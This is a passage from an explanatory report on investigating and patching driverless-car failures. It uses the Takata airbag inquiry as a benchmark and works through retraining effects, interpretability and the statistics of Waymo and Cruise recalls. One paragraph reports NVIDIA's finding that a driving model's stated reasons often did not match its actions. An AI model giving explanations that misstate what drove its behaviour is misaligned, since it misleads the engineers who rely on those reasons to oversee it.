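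The *Predictive Aging Model Final Report*, a 2019 study by the same team, which Northrop Grumman had since taken over, extended the predictions to newer designs. The table shows the predicted number of years before an inflator has a 1% chance of bursting in a crash, for the 1% of cars whose use exposes them to the harshest conditions. The figures are for car models with the hottest cabins.

| Inflator | Miami | Atlanta | Phoenix | Detroit |
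|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger side, no drying agent | 9 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Driver side, no drying agent | 9 | 17 | over 30 | 25 |
| Driver side, with drying agent | 24 | over 30 | over 30 | over 30 |

The last two rows come close to a direct test of the cause. If moisture causes the damage, keeping the propellant dry should prevent it, and in the model a drying agent adds 15 years in Miami. Northrop Grumman (2022) examined 900 newer inflators, all with a drying agent, that carmakers had collected mainly from the hottest and most humid region. It found no sign of the damage that the older ones had shown at the same age. The team's most cautious prediction for these newer designs was 19 to 21 years, up from 16 or 17 for similar inflators in the 2019 study.

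None of this predicts which individual inflator will burst. In Orbital ATK's data for one car model, 45 of 544 inflators from Miami-Dade County failed when fired, compared with 3 of 192 from Duval County in the north of Florida. The explanation accounts for the difference between the counties, but about 92% of the Miami-Dade inflators still worked. Blomquist says there was no way to tell whether a particular installed inflator was safe, so carmakers had to replace them all. The two models also give different estimates for cooler places. For Detroit, Exponent's estimate is 14.5 years and Northrop Grumman's is 21, a large gap even though they use different danger thresholds. TK Global, which took over what remained of Takata, said in 2019 that it had found no accelerated ageing test that translates directly into years on the road.

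Finding the cause also took a long time. Ten years passed between the rupture of May 2004 and the theory about heat and humidity, and two more before the regulator published the supporting tests. Takata caused some of the delay. TK Holdings admits that in 2000 the company's final test reports to carmakers left out some failures and altered other results. Experts later concluded that those test failures had a different cause, so honest reports might have stopped Takata from selling the inflators and still not revealed why they would age badly.

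### Fault trees

Orbital ATK organised its search as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure and works back to everything that could produce it. Branches meet at either an OR gate, where any one of the causes below is enough, or an AND gate, where all of them must be present. Takata's ageing fault is an AND gate with three inputs: propellant without a drying agent, years of temperature cycles in hot, damp conditions, and seals that let moisture in, so removing any one should prevent the rupture. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) credits this kind of analysis with finding weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed.

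If engineers know how likely each cause is, they can also calculate the probability of the failure. Suppose a car has two braking channels, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip. The car loses its brakes only if both fail, which is an AND gate. If the channels fail independently, the probability is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as water in a connector they share. The tree gains an OR gate, because the car can lose its brakes through two separate failures or one shared one:

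P(no brakes) ≈ (0.99 × 1/10,000)² + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in a million

The shared 1% makes the failure about 100 times as likely. A third channel on the same connector would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for 99% of the probability of failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, explains that redundancy cannot bring it below the probability of the shared cause.

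An engineer can use a wiring diagram to find a connector that two parts share. Two neural networks may miss the same things because the drives used to train both lacked a certain kind of scene, but no diagram shows that gap or what share of their misses it causes.

The Takata method worked for three reasons, all of which apply much less to learned driving software. First, investigators could test the inflator separately from the rest of the car, and could even burn the propellant alone in a thick steel vessel. When the pressure still rose uncontrollably there, they could rule out the filter, the igniter and the airbag module. Second, the physics was already known, so they could relate measurements of pore size to pressure. Third, the repair had local effects, because a new inflator doesn't change how a car steers.

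### Retraining on similar scenes

Take an invented failure. At dusk, a driverless car brakes late for a man carrying a ladder across the road, because its perception network didn't recognise him as a person until he was very close. Nobody is hurt. The developer would typically respond in these steps:

1. An engineer confirms from the log that the network missed the man.
2. The team searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes and finds 5,000 short clips of people carrying ladders. It may add simulated ones.
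3. People or software label the person in each clip.
4. The team adds 4,500 of the clips to the training data and trains the network again, either from scratch or starting from the existing weights.
5. It tests the new network on the other 500 clips and on a large collection of older scenes.
6. If the results are good enough, the new version goes through the company's release tests and out to the fleet.

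Retraining often works, as Zheng and colleagues' experiments with rare scenarios showed, and it is much faster than the Takata investigation was. But a developer can retrain a network without asking what was wrong with the old one.

Step 2 can go wrong because the team has to decide what makes a scene "similar". The team searched for ladders because a person looking at the scene notices the ladder. The network may have missed the man because the ladder hid the outline of his shoulders, his coat matched the hedge behind him, or few people in the training data crossed at that angle at dusk. If the coat was the problem, the new clips might help only by accident, and a man in the same coat without a ladder would still be in danger. Search tools that compare scenes by the network's internal description have the same problem. If that description leaves out the feature that mattered, the search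 will match scenes on something else.

If the new network passes all 500 test clips, then by the rule of three its failure rate is probably below 0.6% on scenes like the ones the team chose to collect. Takata's early recalls had the same flaw. The company recalled inflators from the same batch or the same press as the ones that had burst, before it knew which similarities mattered.

### Why fixing one scene can change another

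A network's response to the man with the ladder comes from millions of weights, nearly all of which also affect its response to other scenes. An engineer can't identify one weight as the faulty part, and retraining changes more than the weights responsible for the mistake.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it gives every object a score

score = 1.2 × (upright shape) − 0.5 × (long horizontal shape)

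and treats anything above 1 as a person. The negative weight is sensible, since long horizontal things are usually barriers or trailers. A man carrying a ladder has both shapes in full, so he scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the network misses him.

Training on him changes each weight in proportion to its input. His two inputs are equal, so both weights go up by the same amount, say 0.2, to 1.4 and −0.3. His score rises to 1.1, and the network now recognises him. But a signpost with 0.8 of an upright shape and nothing horizontal used to score 0.96 and now scores 1.12, so the car will brake for signposts. Every step of the repair was correct, yet it caused a new error in a scene with no ladder and no person.

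The same thing happens in a large network. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of slopes that describe how the error on scene *x* changes as each weight increases. A small training step on scene *z* changes the error on *x* by approximately

change in error on *x* ≈ −η × *g*(*x*) · *g*(*z*)

where η is the size of the step and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, practice on *z* also helps with *x*. If it is negative, practice on *z* makes *x* worse. Developers keep old scenes in the training data to counteract such damage, and if the training data had included signposts, further steps would have pushed their score back down. That protects only the scenes that someone has put in the collection.

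*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls the general problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the pattern of values in one input changes, retraining the model may change the weight it gives to every other input. Changes to the training settings or the choice of data can have similarly wide effects. The paper draws on experience with large commercial systems and reports no experiment, so it shows that practitioners knew about the problem but doesn't measure how large it is.

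Sculley and colleagues also warned about corrections built on top of other models, which matters for cars made of several modules. Suppose a perception network places pedestrians half a metre closer to the car than they really are. Engineers tune the planner until the car passes people at a comfortable distance, with a perceived gap of 1 metre and a true gap of 1.5 metres. If a later version of the network gets the distance right, the planner will still leave 1 metre, so the more accurate network will make the car worse by bringing it half a metre closer to everyone it passes.

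### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Retraining can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the new data. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, all the copies were right about 76% of the time, with a typical spread of a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was about 20% and the spread was more than 2 points.

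The training data and the test together don't determine how a network will behave elsewhere, because many different sets of weights do equally well on both. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. One copy of the network may rely more on outlines and another more on texture, and the difference shows only when something blurs the texture. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on the same recorded driving, but from different random starting points, differed widely in how well they drove in a simulator.

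A single score can also hide how many individual answers have changed between versions. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the name "negative flip" to a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The number of errors after an update is

new errors = old errors − errors fixed + negative flips

Suppose an old network fails on 1,000 of 100,000 test scenes and its replacement fails on 800. The update could have fixed 200 failures and introduced none, or fixed 500 and introduced 300. Failures fall by 20% either way, but in the second case the car makes 300 new mistakes in places where its earlier record gave people reason to trust it. The trouble Waymo's cars had with school buses may be a real example of the second case.

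Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when the new classifier was clearly more accurate overall. They reduced the number of flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, giving extra weight to cases the old one had got right. This didn't eliminate the flips, and it can also preserve the old model's mistakes, which is a drawback for a developer trying to correct a fault. Using a group of networks instead of one also helped, because some of the differences between individual networks average out, but a car has limited time and computing power for each decision.

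More recent work on driving has measured average improvement better than new errors. In the 2025 scaling study by Waymo's researchers, for instance, average error fell smoothly, but many individual scenes could still have changed from right to wrong, and many others from wrong to right. A developer would have to compare the two versions scene by scene to count these changes. Operators have the data to do that but seldom publish it.

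### How far can engineers trace a driving error?

In one respect, software failures are much easier to investigate than mechanical ones. An airbag inflator can burst only once, and Takata never recovered the one that burst in 2004. After a driving failure, engineers can use the log to show exactly the same camera images to exactly the same network as often as they like, provided they have kept the recording and the software version and controlled for small timing differences in the computer.

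They can also change one thing at a time. In the ladder example, they might erase the ladder, brighten the scene or give the man a different coat. If the network recognises him only when the ladder is gone, the ladder matters in this scene. This is an experiment on cause and effect, with the usual risk that the network is responding to an artefact of the editing.

This finding is still not a root cause in the sense used for Takata, because it concerns one scene. The engineers next need to form a theory and use it to predict other failures. Suppose they think the ladder matters because it hides the man's shoulders. Then the old network should also miss people carrying surfboards and planks. They collect 1,000 unseen clips of people carrying such objects and 1,000 otherwise similar clips of people carrying nothing. If the network misses 180 people in the first set and 4 in the second, the engineers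 have used the theory to predict failures that nobody had seen.

The same clips can show what retraining achieved. If the new network recognises people with ladders but still misses 170 of the 1,000 with surfboards and planks, it has learned only about ladders and the fault remains. If the misses fall to about 5 in each group, the retraining has probably removed a more general fault. This test requires little beyond the extra clips, and it would provide evidence about the cause as well as checking the patch.

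#### Modules and written rules

In a modular system, engineers can also see where along the chain the error began. The best public example is a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a human safety driver killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

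This explanation comes close to the standard of the Takata investigation. It identifies a design flaw and lets us predict that the same system would misjudge anything that crossed its path while the system kept reclassifying it, whether a person with a bicycle or one with a pushchair. Uber's engineers could change the rule about past movements without retraining anything. The investigators could find this flaw because the software kept a readable list of objects and the rule was written in code. It is harder to explain why the perception software kept reclassifying the object, and the answer wouldn't be found in a line of code.

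Changing even a rule written in code can affect situations the engineer wasn't trying to fix. Suppose a car's software discards a police officer's signal to stop three seconds after the officer goes out of view. Engineers could find that number in the code, predict that any longer obstruction will cause trouble, and change it to 60 seconds. Now the car may sit at a junction for a minute after the officer has left. But the engineers know what they changed, so they at least know which situations to test.

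#### Tracing errors to the training data

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that led a network to make a particular mistake. Koh and Liang set out one method in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In principle, an engineer could remove one training example, retrain the network and see whether the mistake goes away, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. Influence functions estimate the result from the slopes defined above:

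effect on *x* of giving more weight to example *z* ≈ −*g*(*x*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)

where *H* describes how the slopes themselves change as the weights change. A negative value means that the example reduces the error on *x*, and a positive one means that it makes the error worse.

In the case of the man with the ladder, the most harmful training examples might be 300 clips in which a labeller had marked workers with ladders as part of the scaffolding. That would be a good explanation because the team could correct the labels, retrain and check whether the fault had gone. The team could also predict other faults wherever the same labeller had worked.

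The mathematics assumes that training has settled at a well-behaved minimum, which large networks don't usually reach, and *H* is far too big to calculate exactly. Basu, Pope and Feizi showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be poor for deep networks and depend on details such as the network's depth and how it was trained. The listed examples are therefore only possible causes, which an engineer needs to confirm by retraining. A more basic limit is that attribution ranks only examples that are in the training data, but a car often fails in an unusual situation because the data contained no relevant examples.

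#### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing. The simplest tools produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the heat map for the missed pedestrian highlights the hedge, the engineer has a useful clue. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that some popular methods produced much the same map after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones, so those maps can't explain what the network has learned.

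*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it would score very well on recorded drives. On the road it would be useless, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Retraining it on more recordings with the light in them wouldn't help. An engineer who looked inside the network and found that it relied on the light would know the root cause, and could solve the whole problem by covering the light.

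Real networks are rarely that easy to interpret. Some of the most detailed work has been on language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, traced chains of internal features from input to output, and tested parts of those chains by suppressing features and seeing how the output changed. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining a quarter of a car's failures would be progress, but a crash investigator couldn't choose which failures those were.

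Some developers now train driving models to state reasons for their actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces a planned path and a short explanation, such as slowing down for a pedestrian near the kerb. In tests on difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path. NVIDIA reports that further training to make the reasons and actions agree raised its measure of consistency by 37%. The score must therefore have started at no more than about 73% of its maximum, so before that training the model's stated reasons often didn't match its actions.

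Even when the explanation a model generates fits the car's action, it may not give the real cause. If the explanation is that the car slowed for a pedestrian, an engineer can test this by removing the pedestrian from the recorded scene and running the model again. If the car still slows down, the pedestrian wasn't the only cause, and perhaps not a cause at all.

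## What happened when known faults were patched?

Waymo recalled its driving software at least eight times between February 2024 and November 2026. Each time, it changed the software, limited where its cars could drive, or both, and kept the fleet operating. For some of these recalls, and for one by Cruise, the public record is detailed enough to examine whether anyone identified the cause, whether the patch addressed it, and whether later failures had the same cause.

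In the first section's formula for the failure rate, a software change is meant to reduce *p*, the share of encounters with a given situation that end in failure. An operating limit, such as keeping cars off freeways, reduces *e*, the number of those encounters per mile. The limit works immediately, even if nobody knows why the cars fail, but the failures will return when the operator lifts it unless *p* has fallen.

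### The school-bus hotfix

In mid-September 2025, Waymo rolled out a software release, dated 20 August, that changed how its automated driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. The software also had an older feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

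Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). If it is right, the failure was a regression, because the older feature caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed.

The first event that Waymo linked to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded away. A media report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing near students who were getting off. The investigators had only this one report, but they thought there had probably been other incidents because Waymo's cars were driving about two million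 miles a week.

Waymo had also noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed a hotfix, an urgent change, on all 3,067 affected cars. The hotfix was meant to stop the ADS from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus.

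This causal explanation is fairly good because it identifies an interaction between two parts of the software and predicts when the failures should start and stop. All 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the fault fell between 25 September and 14 November, as predicted. But Waymo decided which citations to link, which makes the match weaker evidence.

### School-bus incidents after the hotfix

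Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It said it believed its recent fixes were enough to improve safety, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the hotfix had reached every affected car, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then drove past it, as described in the first section.

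The January fault appears to differ from the one in the recall. The hotfix changed how the ADS weighed waiting for a bus against blocking other vehicles, whereas in January the car moved because a remote agent wrongly answered "No" when it asked whether the bus had active signals. Waymo did not mention remote assistance when it described the hotfix. But six weeks before the January incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain when the ADS or a remote agent could decide to drive on despite a stopped school bus.

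So Waymo cars probably pass stopped buses for at least two reasons, and the one Waymo found first may have hidden the other. In Takata's inflators, a factory fault similarly hid the ageing fault. The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Any of these could have a third cause or mean that the hotfix only partly worked.

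In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. The agency wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

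Most of the incidents could have come after the hotfix even if it helped, because the cars drove much further afterwards. If they averaged 2 million miles a week in the eight weeks up to 17 November, and 3 million a week in the 14 or so school weeks from then until mid-March, they drove 16 million miles before the hotfix and about 42 million after it. Even if the hotfix had halved the failure rate, about 57% of the incidents would still have come after it. On these assumptions, and ignoring chance, most of the incidents would come after the hotfix only if the rate fell by less than about 62%.

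A better estimate would require the number of incidents in each period, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author read the agency's filing.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, its cars received 12 citations linked to the fault in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between mid-March and early November 2026, even if the fleet had not grown. If Waymo's claim is accurate and the school districts enforced the law as strictly as before, the cars' behaviour must have improved a great deal.

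But citations don't capture every failure. The event Waymo identified as the first, on 22 September 2025, drew no citation, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. Waymo also didn't identify which change had made the difference. The evidence suggests that the November hotfix wasn't enough, and that something Waymo did later may have been enough.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones led to two recalls in five months. The table separates Waymo's software changes from the limits that the company or California placed on where the cars could drive. The dates up to June come from Waymo's amended filing for the first recall, sent to NHTSA on 2 July. The autumn incident counts come from Rivers.

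| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Failure |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures and responded to them | Operating limit |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Failure |
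| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again | Operating limit |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installed new software on every car capable of driverless operation | Software change |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving | Limit lifted |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Failure |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | Failure |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Operating limit |
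| By 17 November | Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere | Operating limit |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a second recall, with the software remedy still in development | Recall |

Freeway driving restarted quickly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still listed the remedy as under development. Waymo later said it had begun installing the software on 16 June. It said only that it "began to resume" freeway driving on 25 June, so some passengers may have waited longer for freeway trips.

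#### Was the cause known?

Waymo said the spring failures may have happened because the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the ADS might detect the cones correctly but drive between them to avoid a truck drifting out of its lane. In the second, it fails to recognise that the cones mean the lane is closed. A passenger whose car entered a construction zone in May told CBS News that it sped up despite the signs and lights. That would fit the second explanation better, but one rider's account isn't enough to establish the cause.

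On 19 May a Waymo committee restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and deal with the "root causes". Freeway driving restarted 37 days later. A week after that, Waymo amended its filing but still wrote "and/or" and left the field for the cause blank. Waymo's engineers may have known more than the company wrote, but outsiders can't tell which fault produced which event.

The new software was meant to address both possibilities by recognising construction zones better, giving them more priority over other hazards, and slowing the car when the ADS detected that it might be in one. Waymo separately changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote agents help more once a car was in a construction zone.

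This kind of operational change can prevent failures only at closures the company knows about. The measures that followed the Phoenix events, for instance, improved how Waymo tracked and responded to closures, but a month later seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from an adjacent open lane.

#### Did the autumn failures share the cause?

Some of the autumn incidents were of the kind the June software was supposed to prevent. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

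The incident on Interstate 280 the next day is harder to classify. A Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the ADS detected that it might be in a construction zone. Press accounts don't mention construction at the roadblock, so the improvement may not have applied.

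According to The Straits Times, Waymo said the November recall stemmed from unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, and that none of these events caused a collision or an injury. The reported statement does not give a cause for this behavior. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. The two generations may share a fault, or Waymo may have included the newer one as a precaution.

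California's DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

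The ban removes the danger but also stops the driving that would best show whether a new patch works. Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. That testing is useful, but whenever a specialist takes over, engineers will have to estimate what the car would have done alone, as with any disengagement.

Cars kept entering closed lanes after the June remedy, and neither recall came with a public explanation detailed enough to predict where they would do so next.

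### The Cruise crash

The most complete public explanation of a driverless car's failure is for the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. After a human-driven car threw the woman into its path, the Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, the engineering firm that had modelled Takata's inflators for Honda, to reconstruct the crash, and published the findings in January 2024. The important steps were:

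1. The ADS detected the collision but wrongly identified it as a side impact.
2. It lost track of the woman, although one of the car's cameras still showed her legs.
3. Its designers had programmed it to pull out of traffic after a collision of that type, instead of staying where it was.

In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these failures, because the ADS would not have dragged the woman if it had identified the impact correctly, kept track of her or stayed put. The explanation also implies that the same software could move off after other frontal impacts that it mistook for side impacts.

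Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software's response to collisions. It said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash.

So the patch addressed a cause that someone had identified. No one can say whether it worked on the road. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing any improvement would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. But California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company did not resume driverless service before General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

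### A patch with no known recurrence

Waymo's recall of February 2024 is a more encouraging example. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that the company recalled 444 cars after two of its cars had minor collisions in Arizona because the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo said at the time that both cars had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup wasn't moving in the direction it faced.

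Waymo identified a cause and aimed its software update at it. The later recalls involved a utility pole, gates and chains, school buses, floodwater, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, but not towed vehicles. That is some evidence that the fix worked, but not proof, because a minor recurrence might never lead to another recall.

Even if Waymo's cars never misjudged such a truck again, that might not show that the fix worked, because the earlier rate is based on one encounter and is very uncertain. The cars had driven just over 7 million rider-only miles by late 2023, and they drove about 264 million more by the end of June 2026. If they used to meet and misjudge such a truck once every 7 million miles, an unrepaired fleet should have done so about 38 more times, and no recurrence would be overwhelming evidence of a successful fix. But at the low end of the 95% range, the rate would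 be once every 280 million miles, and an unrepaired fleet would have a 39% chance of no recurrence over the later miles.

Whether a patch fixed a fault also depends on which failures count as the same. Later in 2024 Waymo recalled more than 670 cars after one hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 because of 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA had described several of the incidents it was investigating as collisions with "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid. The second recall dealt with a new failure if the first is defined as hitting a pole, but if it is defined as hitting any stationary object in plain view, Waymo needed more than one recall to deal with it. Some of the gate and chain collisions happened before the pole crash, so not all of them can count as failures of the pole patch.

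Recalls also make patching look less successful than it is. Developers find and repair many faults during testing, and successful repairs are usually not made public, so the few recalls described here can't show what fraction of all patches succeed.

Robotaxi operators also have a big advantage over ordinary carmakers because they own the cars. Waymo put the school-bus hotfix on all the affected vehicles in under two weeks, without having to persuade any owner to visit a dealer. Even a partial fix can prevent many failures if it reaches the whole fleet that quickly.

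### How long must an operator watch a fix?

Suppose a fleet had a failure once every 10 million miles before a patch. To show at 95% confidence that the patch has lowered the rate at all, the fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence. At 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drove in mid-2026, that takes seven and a half weeks. If the failure happens once during that time, the fleet has to drive 47 million miles in total. Showing that the patch has cut the rate to a tenth of what it was takes 300 million miles without a recurrence, or almost a year and a half.

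Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old rate as known exactly. Engineers usually have to estimate it from a handful of failures. Suppose the fleet had *x* failures in *m* miles before the patch and none in *n* miles after it. If the patch did nothing, each of those failures could have fallen anywhere in the combined distance, and the chance that all of them fell in the first part is

P(none after the patch) = (*m* / (*m* + *n*))ˣ

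Setting this to 5% gives the failure-free distance needed. In every row of the table, the recorded failure rate before the patch is one per 10 million miles.

| Failures before the patch | Miles before the patch | Clean miles needed after it | Weeks at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 190 million | 48 |
| 2 | 20 million | 69 million | 17 |
| 3 | 30 million | 51 million | 13 |
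| 10 | 100 million | 35 million | 9 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 30 million | 7.5 |

Patching a fault after its first failure is usually the responsible thing to do, but the company may need almost a year to find out whether the patch worked.

Waymo's freeway service shows how misleading a period without incidents can be. Waymo began the service in November 2025 and stopped it on 19 May 2026, about 27 weeks later. The incidents that it dated in its June filing all happened on three days. Counting days makes more sense here than counting cars, because several cars with the same software can drive into the same closure. The first incident in the November recall happened on 1 October, 14 weeks after the service restarted.

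If the June patch had done nothing, and every week of freeway driving had carried the same risk, the chance of 14 clean weeks would have been (27/41)³, or 29%. Anyone who declared the problem solved in September would therefore have had very little evidence. Reaching 95% confidence that the patch had helped would have taken about 46 clean weeks. Waymo mentioned "other events" before the June recall without dating them, and counting those would reduce the number of weeks needed. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly.

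Fixes for more common failures are much easier to check. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars received about one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. By the same formula, about 4 million miles without a citation would have been enough to show some improvement. The fleet could drive that far in two weeks when schools were open.

School holidays can greatly delay the testing of a patch for a rarer failure. Suppose the hotfix of 17 November 2025 had been for a school-bus failure that happened once per 10 million miles during term time. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have needed 15 school weeks to drive the 30 million clean miles and, with breaks for Thanksgiving, Christmas and spring, would not have finished until late March. A patch installed at the start of June would get almost no test before the middle of August, however far the fleet drove over the summer. Flooding and snow are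 also seasonal, so an operator may have to wait a year for the right conditions to return.

Counting encounters instead of miles avoids much of this problem. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, one failure per 10 million miles is one in 2,000 encounters, and the fleet needs about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show an improvement. An operator could collect them faster by sending cars along school-bus routes, and miles driven during school holidays would not add to the count. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA told Waymo to report how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer does not appear to be public.

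## How is a new software release judged safe enough to drive?

Every patch reaches the fleet in a new software release. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system whose failure rate nobody has measured. When deciding whether a release is safe enough to drive, the operator usually has a long record for the old version but only a short one for the new version.

The strictest way to judge a new release is to disregard all miles driven on earlier software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) warns that a fleet's mileage evidence "will be invalidated as soon as changes are made to the code". If so, a fleet with monthly releases could never show that any of them matches the human death rate. The most lenient way is to count every old mile in full, but in September 2025 that would have meant judging Waymo's new release by miles driven before its school-bus fault existed.

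### Carrying old miles over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues worked out a method between these extremes. It extends their conservative Bayesian calculation, which looks for the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs, from one failure rate to two. A joint prior gives a probability to each pair of rates, one for the old version and one for the new. In their example the assessor believes only that:

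- there is a 90% chance that the old version's death rate is at most one in 9.2 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers;
- there is a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one;
- neither rate can be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst joint prior puts all its probability on three pairs. Let *a* be the clean miles driven by the old version, *b* those driven by the new one, *p* the human death rate and ε the goal. After the driving, the pairs have these weights:

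| Old version | New version | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | (φ − 0.1) × exp(−ε(*a* + *b*)) |
| Very slightly worse than a human | Very slightly worse than a human | 0.1 × exp(−*p*(*a* + *b*)) |
| Almost perfect | Very slightly worse than a human | (1 − φ) × exp(−*pb*) |

The assessor's confidence that the new version matches human drivers is the top weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The bottom row lowers that confidence, and miles on the old version can't rule that row out because an almost perfect old version would also have a clean record. Only miles on the new version reduce that row's weight.

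Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in that version. The table shows how many miles the new version still needs. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 100%, 99% and 80%, rounding the last to about 170 million miles. The other values come from the formula.

| Belief that the new version is no worse (φ) | Confidence before it drives | Clean miles needed for 95% |
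|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | 90% | 73 million |
| 90% | 84% | 117 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million |

A 1% doubt about a release requires 19 million miles of driving. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need almost five weeks to cover that distance, and a developer that updates its software monthly would have replaced the release by then.

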